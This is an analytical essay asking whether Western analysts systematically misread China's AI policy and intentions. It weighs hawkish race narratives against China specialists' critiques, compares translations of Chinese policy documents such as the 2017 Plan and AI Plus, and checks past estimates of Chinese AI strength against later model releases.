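# Do Western Analysts Systematically Misread China's AI Policy and Intentions?

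## The two readings of China's AI effort and who holds them

In July 2017 China's State Council, the country's cabinet, issued the New Generation AI Development Plan (the 2017 Plan), which aimed for world-leading artificial intelligence by 2030. Many American officials, congressional commissions and AI companies have since put forward a "race narrative," in which the United States and China are competing to reach decisive AI first and the loser faces domination. The hawks see China's AI effort as a state-led bid for dominance and think US policy should treat it as one. The skeptics, many of them China specialists, answer that such assessments overstate or misdescribe China's AI strength, policy or aims. Most people in both camps are American, so the charge that "Western analysts" misread China comes largely from other Western analysts.

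Much of the disagreement is about AI that does not yet exist. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that matches or exceeds people at essentially all intellectual tasks, and superintelligence means AI far more capable than any human at nearly everything. Many writers expect AGI to lead quickly to superintelligence through recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly does the research that produces better AI. Skeptics talk more about diffusion, the spread of a technology through the whole economy, as distinct from its invention. Diffusion is the aim of AI Plus, the program for using AI across industry, science, consumption and government that China's State Council set out in August 2025.

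### What systematic misreading would mean

A misreading is systematic if it recurs and leans one way. An analyst who overrates a Chinese model one year and underrates another the next has made two mistakes, but not a systematic one. Statisticians would call errors noise if they average out to zero over many judgments, and bias if they don't. A list of hawkish blunders is therefore not enough to show that Western analysts systematically misread China. That also requires counting errors in the other direction and checking the skeptics' judgments the same way.

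It also matters whether an analyst has misjudged China's AI strength, its policy or its intentions. Strength (models, chips, talent and money) can be measured, and later events correct bad estimates. Policy is what the government has ordered, funded or forbidden, which anyone can check by reading the documents and following the budgets. Intentions are harder to judge because nobody outside the leadership observes them, so analysts have to infer them from strength and policy. An analyst can be right about strength and wrong about intentions, and people often mistake evidence of one for evidence of the other.

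### The hawks' case in their own texts

Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) in 2018, and Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, chaired it. The commissioners wrote in their 2021 *Final Report* that China had the "might, talent, and ambition" to overtake the United States in AI within a decade. In *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair*, Schmidt and his vice chair, Robert Work, called China an AI peer in many areas and a leader in some applications. NSCAI's *A Strategy for Competition and Cooperation* cites as evidence indexes that showed America ahead but the gap closing, Chinese advances in language processing and facial recognition, respected Chinese research papers, and a "constellation of AI plans" for ministries, universities and companies. Nearly all of this evidence concerns China's strength. The commissioners judged its intentions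 by the ambition in its published plans and the nature of its government. They wrote that none of the rest would worry them if China were not under single-party rule hostile to American interests. They also recommended a regular science and technology dialogue with Beijing and opposed cutting all commercial ties.

Schmidt has since changed his picture of China more than his conclusion. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), he, Dan Hendrycks and Alexandr Wang warned that officials in a race might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI rather than fall behind a rival. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) quote the passage at length in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*. In August 2025, Schmidt and the analyst Selina Xu argued in a New York Times essay, excerpted by the blog New Savanna (2025), that China was "far less concerned" than Silicon Valley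 with AI that surpasses humans. By December, in *How the U.S. Can Lead*, Schmidt (2025) was describing several overlapping contests, though he still thought AGI could shift the global balance of power. In March 2026, he and Xu turned to robots and drones in *China Could Dominate the Physical AI Future*. Between 2021 and 2025, his fear shifted from China leading in AI generally to China winning at using AI while America chased AGI. Analysts at CSET, a security and technology research center at Georgetown University, agreed with him about the diffusion of AI but denied that China had played down AGI.

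Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote the most dramatic version of the race narrative in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He thought AGI by 2027 was "strikingly plausible" and expected that a lead of only months could then be decisive (excerpted in Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, 2025). He was more careful about China than his reputation suggests. He wrote that "if and when" the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) mobilized, it would be a formidable adversary, but not that Beijing was already racing. He based this on China's capacity to build power plants and chips, and on American labs' poor protection against theft. Soon afterwards he started a hedge fund based on the same thesis, which now manages over $1.5 billion, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*.

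OpenAI used the narrative in its 2025 proposals to the White House for the administration's AI Action Plan, which set democratic American AI against "CCP-built autocratic, authoritarian AI". Transformer counted more than 30 mentions of China, with one in every policy proposal, from faster data-center construction to looser copyright limits on training data. OpenAI's main evidence was R1, the new model from the Chinese firm DeepSeek, which is evidence of China's AI strength but only weak evidence of what its leaders want. According to the New Yorker, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a much stronger claim in 2017, when he told US intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project". One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch.

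Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, starts his argument from political systems. In his 2024 essay "Machines of Loving Grace" he proposed that allied democracies build AI quickly, deny rivals key chips, and share the benefits with countries that join them. In January 2025 he added that even if the US and China had equally good AI, China could probably direct more talent, capital and focus to military uses. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) develops the case through two scenarios. In one, American models lead by 12 to 24 months and democracies set the rules. In the other, Chinese labs keep pace and AI makes repression easier. To bring about the first scenario, Anthropic wants tighter chip controls, action against distillation (training a model on the outputs of a stronger one) and more exports of American AI.

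Anthropic documents its claims more fully than the others, and its evidence supports more than one conclusion. Facial recognition and mass data collection in Xinjiang, and the Chinese military's purchases of DeepSeek models to coordinate drone swarms, are evidence of present conduct. The analysis it cites on computing power, which projects that Huawei will produce just 4% of Nvidia's aggregate computing power in 2026 and 2% in 2027, is evidence of weakness. Anthropic says Chinese models are close to the frontier (the most capable models at a given time) because of talent, smuggled or rented chips, and distillation. Its evidence on intentions is state spending of tens of billions of dollars, the writings of military strategists, and the general observation that both governments speak of a competition. Even without a Chinese AGI program, its argument requires only that the Chinese government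 would misuse near-frontier AI once it had it, which the record in Xinjiang supports.

### The skeptics and their differences

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, translates Chinese writing on AI in his newsletter ChinAI and argues that national power comes from diffusion, which takes decades and which China does badly. Matt Sheehan, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, says China's leaders ask what AI can do for their economic, political and social goals five years from now. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who works at CSET, questions how much a lead is worth. Rendall and colleagues cite her for the view that espionage could make any advantage short-lived. Concordia AI, an AI safety consultancy in Beijing, argues that a diffusion strategy suits a country with strong industry and few advanced chips. ChinaTalk is Jordan Schneider's newsletter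 and podcast on Chinese technology and policy.

These analysts disagree about how well China is spreading AI and about what will decide the contest. Ding reports that Chinese businesses adopt cloud computing at half the American rate, while CSET's analysts think China is ahead in spreading AI through society. According to StationLM's *Jordan Schneider Thinks the Real AI Race Is About Compute, Not Models* (2026), Schneider thinks access to computing power will decide the contest, a view closer to Anthropic's than to Ding's. They agree more about China's intentions. Chan (2026), a Brookings Institution fellow, told a House committee that Chinese policymakers want a general-purpose technology to boost many sectors, and that AGI is not their goal.

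Ding's reply to Anthropic, ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, attacks seven assumptions. The main disagreement is over speed. Anthropic expects a military to field a new AI capability in weeks. Ding replies that electricity took decades to change armies, mostly through communications, transport and logistics. If AI follows the same pattern, he argues, the long-run harm of chip controls, a Chinese chip industry that no longer needs America, outweighs the short-run gains. He concedes in his footnotes that Chinese rules on software flaws might oblige a lab to share a dangerous hacking model with the state first. He gives little direct answer on distillation, and instead remarks that a company that settled a book-piracy case for $1.5 billion is in a poor position to accuse others.

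One of Ding's readers objected that he scarcely considers recursive self-improvement. This is a serious objection. Rendall and colleagues, who oppose racing, wrote in October 2026 that the early stages of recursive self-improvement are arguably visible in AI coding agents' work on AI engineering. If AI can soon improve itself, the history of electricity is a poor guide to how fast its capabilities will grow, though armies and ministries may still be slow to reorganize around them. The disagreement about China is therefore partly about AI, and knowing more about Chinese politics won't settle that part.

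### How race talk might create a race

Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, two Cambridge researchers, made the basic criticism in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018). They distinguished the dangers of race talk from the dangers of a real race and of somebody winning one. Talk can do harm even without a real race, because a government that hears its rival speak of victory has reason to hurry, share less and tolerate weaker safety work. Its hurry then looks like proof that the rival was right, even if the rival's belief was false. Transformer reports a small example from Shanghai in 2025, where a Chinese conference participant complained that the first line of the US AI Action Plan, about a race for global dominance, made things very hard for Chinese advocates of safety guardrails. The remark illustrates how the mechanism would work, but it does not show that Beijing changed course.

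Ó hÉigeartaigh returned to the subject in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), which disputes the strong form of the narrative, in which AI speeds up AI research and, past a certain point, the leader keeps or widens its lead indefinitely. He grants that such a point may plausibly exist but denies that China is racing toward it. He concludes that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors".

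Some hawks accept part of this. Lawfare published the objection that a race implies a finish line and AI competition has none, and Anthropic itself warns that the word "race" falsely implies one. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* adds that leads have been brief in practice, since the most-used model in the coding tool Cursor changed nearly every month in 2025. That evidence covers only the market so far and does not rule out that a lead could start to compound later.

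It is easier to establish who gains from the story. Scale AI, a data company, received a $249 million Defense Department deal in 2022. In January 2025 Alexandr Wang, then its head, bought a full-page newspaper advertisement to tell Donald Trump that America must win "the AI War." Also in 2025, he co-wrote *Superintelligence Strategy*, which warns against racing. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website to tell Californians that a bill requiring safety tests would let China take the lead. Transformer, which collected these cases, also reports that companies draw opposite policies from the same premise, so the premise contributes little to either conclusion. Anthropic wants fewer chips to reach China, while Nvidia, which makes them, says America wins by selling its technology to the world.

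None of this makes the premise false. A company that profits from fear of China may still have judged China correctly, and some people who accept the premise don't sell AI. The historian Niall Ferguson, for example, describes a real and barely controlled race between two superpowers in a Hoover Institution paper (Ferguson 2026). People on the other side have interests too. A Council on Foreign Relations article calls the Chinese argument for a path other than large language models "self-serving", and people who cannot buy enough chips do have a reason to make that argument. Transformer discloses that its main funder has close links with Anthropic. A speaker's interest is a good reason to ask for evidence, but neither side can use it in place of evidence.

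Hawks also reply that prudent governments prepare for what a rival might do and don't need proof of what it plans. Whether this argument holds depends on the payoffs, which *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) sets out as a game. In the hawks' version, each country gets 3 if neither races and 2 if both do. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each country then does better by racing whatever its rival does (4 beats 3, and 2 beats 0), so China's intentions don't affect whether its rival should race.

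Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reject those numbers because a race brings risks, such as preventive war or loss of control over the AI, that the winner also faces. Suppose, for illustration, that these risks cut the payoff of racing alone to 2 and of racing together to 1. If *p* is the chance that China races, racing is worth 2 − *p* to the United States and holding back is worth 3 − 3*p*, so racing is better only when *p* is above one half. Beijing's intentions matter a great deal on these payoffs, and *p* may rise when Washington announces a race. The argument from prudence is sound for steps that do little harm if China turns out not to be racing, such as better intelligence or tighter security at the labs, but it supports racing only if racing is fairly safe.

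### The US-China Commission's Manhattan Project

The leading recommendation in the November 2024 report of the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), which advises Congress, was a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach AGI first. One of its members, Jacob Helberg, told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI". The same day, the journalist Garrison Lovely searched the 793-page report for evidence of this for Obsolete's *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race*. He found a handful of references to AGI, all in the passages that urged America to race. The commissioners had shown that Beijing wants to lead in AI, which the 2017 Plan says openly, but had given no argument that it was racing to build AGI. Their definition of AGI was also muddled, since it required systems to be both as good as humans and better than the best humans.

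This supports Lovely's claim, which was only that a commission with solid evidence that China was racing would presumably have printed it. He did not claim that China was not racing. He compared the episode to the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when American politicians warned of a Soviet lead in missiles. The Soviets turned out to have four intercontinental missiles, while the United States had dozens. The comparison shows that such errors can shape an election and a military budget before anyone corrects them, but it is not evidence about China.

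Commissioner Michael Kuiken gave his defense in an interview with Axios in February 2025, just after DeepSeek's R1 startled Washington. He had told his colleagues to assume China's progress could surprise them at any time, rather than wait for the intelligence agencies to report that China was further ahead than anyone thought. AGI, he said, "seems to be the direction that everyone is headed", and he would rather the American government had it than the Chinese. His vice chair, Randall Schriver, worried more about complacency while China "surged ahead".

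Expecting the worst is defensible as a planning rule, and R1 had just given it some support. But Kuiken was talking mainly about how fast China might advance, while Helberg had made a claim about what China was trying to do. The defense gives no evidence for that claim. It implies that the recommendation needed none, which brings back the question of whether racing is safe. The rule is also biased by design, which is harmless as long as everyone remembers that it is a rule. But when a commissioner presents the assumption to a news agency as a fact about Beijing, readers cannot tell that it is an assumption.

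The commission's own account of China has since changed. USCC's *Two Loops* (2026) contrasts American labs, which bet on computing-intensive frontier models, with a China organized around "open development and rapid deployment" across its economy. Much of that openness consists of open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone may download and run. This account is close to the one skeptics gave in 2024. The commission is no less worried, but in the new paper it worries about China's industrial dominance.

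## How Chinese policy documents are translated and interpreted

Most American claims about China's AI policy go back to a Chinese document that the people repeating the claim know only in English. Someone first chose the document from many others, translated it, judged how much authority it carried, and inferred what Chinese officials would do. Mistakes can enter at any of these steps, and readers who see only the conclusion cannot find them.

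### The 2017 Plan and its goal for 2030

The 2017 Plan is an easy document for analysts to choose because it came from China's cabinet, contains dates and figures, and was soon available in English. The cabinet, called the State Council, released it on July 20, 2017, and by August 1 four specialists (Rogier Creemers, Graham Webster, Paul Triolo and Elsa Kania) had published DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017). DigiChina, now at Stanford, translates and analyzes Chinese technology policy. Analysts often use the plan to represent Chinese policy today, even though it was written five years before ChatGPT.

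In DigiChina's translation of the State Council's 2017 AI plan, China's AI should reach "world-leading levels" by 2030, "making China the world's primary AI innovation center". The word translated as "primary" is 主要 (*zhuyao*), which can mean main, principal or major. Chinese has no articles, so the phrase does not distinguish "the main center" from "a major center". The Foundation for Law and International Affairs, in its translation, *A New Generation of Artificial Intelligence Development Plan*, chose "the major artificial intelligence innovation center of the world". AP's *China announces goal of AI leadership by 2030* has a "leading world center", and Yicai Global's *China Issues Guidelines on Developing AI, Targets USD222 Billion Industry by 2020* has just "a global innovation center". *China accelerates AI development to build AI innovation center* (2024), from China's state news agency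 Xinhua, uses both "the world's major AI innovation center" and "a major global AI innovation center".

"Primary" is a fair translation, then, but firmer than the Chinese. The plan is ambitious even in the softer translation, since the State Council also wrote of a "first-mover advantage" and of occupying the "commanding heights" of AI technology. But the 2030 goals don't name a rival, and the State Council measured China's shortcomings, in areas such as basic theory, core algorithms and high-end chips, against "developed countries" in general. By 2025 OpenAI was telling the White House that China was "determined to overtake us by 2030". OpenAI's claim has some logic, since China can't lead the world without being ahead of America. But it presents a target for China's own standing as a plan aimed at America, and an eight-year-old target is weak evidence of what anyone is determined to do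 now.

The translators published their own interpretations the same day in Creemers, Triolo and colleagues (2017), *China’s Plan to ‘Lead’ in AI*. Creemers denied that the plan was a moonshot, because the Apollo program had one clear objective and this was "a Santa's list of desiderata", with some passages included only to placate parts of the bureaucracy. He also thought it was wrong to see the plan merely as "a Chinese ploy for world domination", since it also responded to worries about health costs in an aging country and traffic in its cities. Triolo and Webster thought the plan reflected the interests of the Ministry of Science and Technology, which was losing influence and had tied AI to nearly all its other programs. Kania put more weight on international competition and military uses, and thought China might surpass the United States. The four had agreed on an English text but still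 drew different conclusions about China, so a better translation would not have resolved their differences.

Sheehan (2018), in *How China's Massive AI Plan Actually Works*, described the plan as a signal from the central government that local governments then acted on unevenly. In a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, he and Scott Singer added that provinces and cities wrote their own AI strategies, built research parks and offered subsidies, each hoping to become a national hub. The plan created no new funding mechanisms but directed existing government venture funds toward AI. Private companies had started working on AI earlier, as The Diplomat's *China's AI Agenda Advances* (2018) and Triolo and Goodrich's *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead* (2018) both noted at the time.

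Hawks misread a target when they treat it as an order that a single organization is carrying out. But dismissing the plan as empty words is also a mistake. Creemers warned against that too, because officials put political capital into such documents and funding follows. A central target is good evidence that much local activity will soon be labeled "AI", but poor evidence of what that activity will be.

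### AGI or general-purpose AI?

The most disputed term in these documents is 通用人工智能 (*tongyong rengong zhineng*), which translators render as either "artificial general intelligence" or "general-purpose AI". These mean very different things in English, since "general-purpose AI" could describe an ordinary chatbot.

Specialists at CSET have disagreed about whether to translate the Chinese term as "AGI". William Hannas and Huey-Meei Chang told Kuo, in *Chinese Artificial General Intelligence*, that the researcher Pei Wang proposed the Chinese term for the same concept that his colleague Ben Goertzel was popularizing as "AGI". Their team found the two terms used interchangeably in thousands of Chinese documents, often with "AGI" in parentheses after the Chinese. But a CSET translator chose "general purpose AI" for Zhu's *The Race to General Purpose Artificial Intelligence*, reasoning that Chinese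 writers usually mean broadly capable AI and not AI that resembles human cognition. Hannas and Chang had themselves avoided "AGI" as ambiguous in a 2022 paper for CSET. The evidence they gave Kuo shows that Chinese researchers know the English concept, but not that an official who put the Chinese term in a plan meant human-level AI. That has to be judged from each document.

The fullest case for the stronger reading is the Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy*, from October 2025, whose author argues that AGI moved from an implicit aim in 2017 to an explicit policy goal. On the other side are a debate that ChinaTalk staged in early 2025 between a "Believer" and a "Skeptic", which its editors awarded to the Skeptic, and Chan (2026), in *Does China care about AGI?*

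In the 2017 Plan the term occurs once, in a box of research topics. DigiChina's translators rendered the phrase containing it as "data-driven common AI data models and theories". Chan translates the phrase as "data-driven AGI mathematical models and theories" and considers it a passing mention. The Jamestown article treats it as part of the State Council's definition of "new generation AI". This is the weakest point in the article's argument, because any later use of "new generation AI", a stock phrase, can then count as a reference to AGI. On this basis the article finds a "tacit endorsement of AGI" in a 2025 speech by Xi Jinping, although Chan notes that the speech did not mention AGI. The article also quotes the term from the 2017 Plan but says a few paragraphs later that policy in 2017 and 2018 "stopped short of invoking" it by name.

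The plan contains better evidence than the disputed phrase. One of its research aims is a blend of human and machine intelligence whose "learning and reflection approach or exceed human intelligence levels". This aim concerns people and machines working together, but it refers more explicitly to human-level performance.

The central-level document that best supports the AGI reading is the readout (official summary) of an April 2023 meeting of the Politburo, the Party's top leadership. The Politburo stressed developing 通用人工智能, a term that ChinaTalk's Skeptic concedes China's top leaders had never used before. Oddly, the Jamestown article does not mention this meeting.

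The Skeptic answers that Party media clarify big announcements afterwards. A couple of months later, an article in *People's Daily*, the Party's newspaper, distinguished specialized AI from general AI that can do many tasks. Chan relies on the same article, but the passage he quotes supports him less well than he suggests. It gives "strong AI" as another name for general AI and describes it as generalizing "in a human-like way". In English, "strong AI" often means human-level AI. But the article's example is a system that takes in text, images and speech and applies what it knows to a new task, which is not far from what the best chatbots were starting to do. The passage doesn't mention surpassing people. If skeptics use *People's Daily* to define these terms, they also have to account for the Believer's example from February 2025, when Gao Wen, a laboratory director who once briefed Xi on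 AI, wrote there of a transition "from weak AI to strong AI".

AI Plus is easier to check because CSET has published a full translation of China's State Council's *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025). The Jamestown author says it "codified AGI-linked targets". In CSET's translation, the numerical targets are for adoption, and the penetration of AI agents and new smart devices, including phones, cars and home appliances, should exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. AGI does not appear in the text, as Chan says. The Jamestown author also adds the word "general" when describing "AI-native" companies, whose operating logics are "rooted in general intelligence" in the author's version but "based on AI" in CSET's.

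The term 通用大模型, "general large models", raises a similar problem. The Jamestown author cites its use at a June 2025 meeting at the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) as a sign that AGI had entered industrial strategy. But MIIT's *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative* (2026), in CSET's translation, calls for deploying three to five "general purpose large models" in manufacturing alongside models specialized for each industry, so "general" here means not confined to one industry.

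The full text of AI Plus also calls for basic theory, new model architectures and "ultra-large-scale" computing clusters, so it doesn't support the ChinaTalk Skeptic's joke that the policy means "AI + literally anything but AGI" either. A laboratory would want all of these whether it was trying to build AGI or better factory software, and the text doesn't show which of these goals the State Council had in mind.

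In March 2026 the term appeared in the 15th Five-Year Plan, which sets national priorities to 2030. The clause, 探索通用人工智能发展路径, means roughly "explore development paths for" either artificial general intelligence or general-purpose AI, depending on the translation. Two contributors to DigiChina's *Forum* (2026) translated the term differently. Triolo, who had helped translate it as "common AI" in 2017, now used "artificial general intelligence", while the writer Johanna Costigan preferred "general-purpose AI". She added that the government's annual work report, issued at the same time, left the term out, which suggests that the interest is long-term rather than urgent. A forum post was titled *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan*, though its author noted that the subject got less than half a sentence in 140 pages. The clause weakens Chan's claim, made a month earlier,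 that few official texts mention AGI, but a plan to "explore" development paths falls well short of declaring a race.

### Safety, security and superpowers

安全 (*anquan*) means both safety, or protection from accidents, and security, or protection from deliberate harm. CSET's translators say in a footnote that they choose between the two at their discretion. The choice can change how a government's aims appear. One of the 2017 Plan's targets for 2025 is an ability to assess and control AI "security" in DigiChina's translation and AI "safety" in the translation from the Foundation for Law and International Affairs. Wei Dai, a computer engineer, complained in a comment on a post by fortyeridania (2017) that DigiChina's translators had used "security" throughout the passage on supervising AI, and he retranslated it with "safety" in most places. In his version the State Council wants to monitor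 and test a risky technology, while in DigiChina's it can sound as if it wants to protect the state.

Always choosing "safety" would mislead in the other direction. Singer and Sheehan point out that "AI safety" in China largely meant content control until about 2023, and that senior experts close to the government began warning only later that humans could lose control of AI. A Western reader who sees "safety assessment" in a Chinese rule may think it means testing for dangerous capabilities, when it mainly concerns what chatbots say about politically sensitive topics such as Tiananmen.

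The suffix 强国 (*qiangguo*), literally "strong nation", causes a similar problem on a smaller scale. In DigiChina's *Translation*, from the start of 2018, the MIIT action plan aims to make China a "manufacturing superpower". CSET now translates the term as "manufacturing powerhouse". "Cyber superpower" sounds menacing by itself, but the 15th Five-Year Plan also applies the suffix to unthreatening goals in transportation and product quality.

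### How much authority a document carries

Central Party documents rank highest, followed by those of the State Council, then those of ministries, which often sign jointly, and then those of provinces and cities. Expert committees, think tanks and newspaper commentators may influence policy but can't make it. Insiders also read meaning into the order of signatures. Singer and Sheehan note that the National Development and Reform Commission, the economic planning agency, was listed second among the seven signatories of the 2023 rules on generative AI, and they take this as a sign of its rise.

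High-ranking Chinese policy documents are usually vague, and lower-ranking bodies later add numbers, deadlines and legal force. *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (Sheehan 2023) lists a Central Committee outline from December 2020 that calls for measures on recommendation algorithms, the software that chooses what users see. Four agencies issued the binding regulation a year later. AI Plus followed the same pattern. In July 2025, Singer and Sheehan described it as a "policy meme", a slogan that helped officials mobilize resources. The State Council issued its document in August, and the eight agencies behind the manufacturing policy then set quotas for 2027, including 1,000 industrial AI agents and 100 high-quality datasets.

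Analysts go wrong when they treat all these texts as expressing a single national position. The Jamestown article's evidence for a national turn to AGI includes competitions in Inner Mongolia and Anhui province with 通用人工智能 in their names. These names show that local officials had picked up a fashionable term, which Chan finds is almost interchangeable with plain "AI" in local documents. Use of the English abbreviation "AGI" is also weak evidence of such a turn. In *Inside China’s Giant AGI Wiki*, Qian describes an "AGI Bar" in Shanghai and an online guide called "Way to AGI" with over 2 million visitors. She found only two articles in the guide about AGI as a concept, and most of the rest was about making money from AI products.

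Skeptics can also apply rank inconsistently, dismissing a text that doesn't fit their argument as too low-ranking and then using a newspaper article to explain away a Politburo statement.

### How AI rules are made, and whom they bind

Many Western accounts leave out the debate within China that precedes a rule. Sheehan worked backward from finished regulations to find where their terms came from, and describes a "policy funnel" in which scholars, journalists, companies and ministries all shape a text before officials issue it. The algorithm regulation began with the Party's anger in 2017 at ByteDance's news apps, which let software rather than editors set the agenda. The final version also protected delivery workers from punishing schedules, because academics and journalists had documented their plight. The internet company Tencent got the toxic word "deepfakes" replaced with "deep synthesis",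 which became part of the next regulation's title.

Draft regulations can change a good deal. In April 2023 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, proposed requiring developers of generative AI to guarantee that their training data and outputs were true and accurate, which no chatbot developer could do. Scholars held roundtables and published amendments, and Baidu and other companies lobbied quietly. The version issued in July 2023 was much milder. An analyst who had read only the draft would have concluded that Beijing was about to stifle China's chatbot industry.

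Singer and Sheehan fit this episode into a cycle. When China's leaders feel technologically weak, they loosen control to promote growth, and when they feel strong, they tighten it. Policy was permissive from 2017 to early 2020, and a crackdown on technology companies followed. ChatGPT and a poor economy then led the leaders to relax control from late 2022. Since DeepSeek's success in early 2025, their confidence has been high, which favors tighter control, but the economy has been weak, which favors looser control. Singer and Sheehan more or less admit that the cycle doesn't predict what happens in this situation, though it does explain the earlier shifts.

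Angela Huyue Zhang, a law professor at the University of Southern California, sees a more constructive role for regulation in her contribution to the DigiChina forum. She describes two techniques in the 15th Five-Year Plan. "Trigger-based regulation" means the state lets a technology grow and steps in when concrete harm appears. "Sandbox regulation" means the state acts first, because some technologies cannot leave the laboratory without new law. Her example is driverless taxis, which by her count had spread to more than 20 Chinese cities but only six American ones. She sees law as part of how China innovates, though she grants that sudden swings in regulation have frightened investors.

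Both accounts describe lenient periods and abrupt interventions but explain them differently. Singer and Sheehan see leniency as a concession the Party makes when it feels behind, so success should bring pressure for control. Zhang sees it as the normal way to treat a new industry, so it should last until something goes visibly wrong. The April 2023 draft is evidence against Zhang's account, since the regulator proposed very strict rules while Baidu's chatbot was still open only to invited users. The softened final version fits her account better. Part of the disagreement comes from their examples. Singer and Sheehan mostly discuss systems that spread information, which the Party has always wanted to control. This reason for control doesn't apply to driverless taxis.

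Sheehan thinks commentators outside China make one of two mistakes about its AI regulations. Some dismiss them as meaningless. Others cite them to make a political point, as when Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, called them a "wake-up call" and warned against letting Beijing write the rules for AI. These positions are hard to reconcile, since meaningless regulations are unlikely to threaten other countries.

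Hawks defend the first with the good argument that Xi and the Party can override their own rules whenever they like. Sheehan accepts that this has a basis in reality, and Singer and Sheehan give examples where officials needed no AI regulation to act. In 2020 the authorities stopped the share sale of Ant Group, a financial technology company, at the last minute. In 2025 officials were reportedly screening DeepSeek's would-be investors, and some of its staff had handed over their passports.

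Companies can't override China's AI rules, and they behave accordingly. Baidu demonstrated its chatbot in March 2023, then waited months for permission to release it to the public. Developers registered 238 generative AI services in 2024, up from 64 the year before. Firms also lobby over draft rules, which suggests that the drafts matter. The rules are therefore good evidence of what a Chinese company may sell and how long approval will take, but they are little evidence of what the army or the security services may do with the same model.

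## How estimates of China's AI strength have compared with events

Estimates of China's AI strength can be checked against events sooner than guesses about its intentions can, so strength is the question on which both camps have a record. Western opinion on it has swung several times since 2017. In *What We Get Wrong About AI & China*, a June 2023 interview, Ding recalled that many observers took the 2017 Plan to mean China already led in AI and called it a "Sputnik moment". A huge Chinese language model called Wu Dao 2.0 caused similar excitement in 2021. Two years later, Ding said, nobody talked about it, and its makers had not published a paper or let the public use it.

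In *China's AI Implementation Gap*, an essay from 2024 or later, Ding describes two opposite estimates from 2020. Graham Allison of Harvard and Eric Schmidt asked whether China was beating America to "AI supremacy", and stressed China's research spending, start-ups and internet companies. The Oxford scholars Carl Frey and Michael Osborne thought China's chances of overtaking America in AI were lower than Japan's chances of dominating computers had seemed in the 1980s.

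ChatGPT then lowered estimates of China's AI strength. In June 2023 Helen Toner, Jenny Xiao and Ding wrote in "The Illusion of China's AI Prowess", a Foreign Affairs article, that China trailed in language models by "years, not months". Ding (2023) repeated the line to the Senate intelligence committee that September in *National security and economic competitiveness implications of AI*. DeepSeek's R1 raised estimates again. In April 2025 the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party put the American lead at about three months, rather than the often-cited 18, according to HSToday's *U.S. House Select Committee Report*. By early 2026 many Americans thought the United States was pulling away again. In July the Chinese start-up Moonshot released Kimi K3, which Aqib Zakaria described in ChinaTalk's *Kimi and Xi* as "shattering that illusion".

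Checking such claims requires a measure that works the same way from year to year. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the number of days between the release of an open-weight model's weights and the earlier date when a publicly available proprietary model first reached the same score on a common index. By this measure, R1 was 130 days behind at release and K3 was 95. The table compares six claims with what happened. The claims were chosen as illustrations and are not a statistical sample.

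| Date | Claim | What happened | Estimate of China's strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Frey and Osborne: China is unlikely to overtake America | China was still behind in December 2026, but only by months | Right so far on the outcome |
| 2021 | Commentators: Wu Dao 2.0 shows bigger, stronger Chinese AI | Nobody discussed it by 2023 | Too high |
| 2021 | NSCAI: China could overtake America within a decade | China was still behind after five years | Undecided until 2031 |
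| June 2023 | Toner, Xiao and Ding: China is "years, not months" behind | R1 was 130 days behind in January 2025 | Too low as a guide to 2025 |
| April 2025 | House Select Committee: the American lead is about three months | R1 had been 130 days behind at release | Slightly too high |
| Early 2026 | Many in American AI: the US is pulling away | K3 was 95 days behind in July 2026 | Too low |

These errors include both overestimates and underestimates, and they look more like overreactions to the latest release than a consistent bias toward alarm. Experts made them too. Ding's 2023 estimate drew on a review of 26 Chinese language models, which had found that Chinese labs took one and a half to two years to match GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model. That was a fair description of the recent past, but the gap soon shrank quickly.

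### Ding's argument about diffusion

Ding's larger argument depends less on how far behind Chinese labs are. He distinguishes a country's innovation capacity, its ability to produce breakthroughs new to the world, from its diffusion capacity. In The New Bazaar's *AI and the Global Battle for Tech Supremacy* (2024), he illustrates the difference with electricity. Factory owners at first gained little from replacing the central steam engine with an electric motor. They gained much more when they powered each machine separately and rearranged the factory, which took many ordinary engineers. In the same period, America sent its best chemistry students to Germany for their doctorates, but it trained a wider base of mechanical engineers and came out ahead.

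He concludes from this that diffusion capacity predicts long-run growth better than innovation capacity does when the two diverge. Analysts who count patents, papers and research spending will overrate a country that is good at inventing technology but poor at adopting it, as many overrated the Soviet Union. He thinks analysts are making the same mistake about China.

Ding's evidence is in *China's Challenges and Capabilities in Human Capital for General-Purpose Technologies* (2023), his testimony to the USCC that February. He split the indicators in the 2020 Global Innovation Index, a United Nations agency's ranking of countries, into two groups. On innovation indicators, such as the quality of the top three universities, China's average rank was 13.8 and America's was 11.9. On diffusion indicators, such as links between businesses and universities, China averaged 47.2 and America 26.9.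 He also cited an index of access to communications technology, on which China ranked 83rd, 67 places behind the United States.

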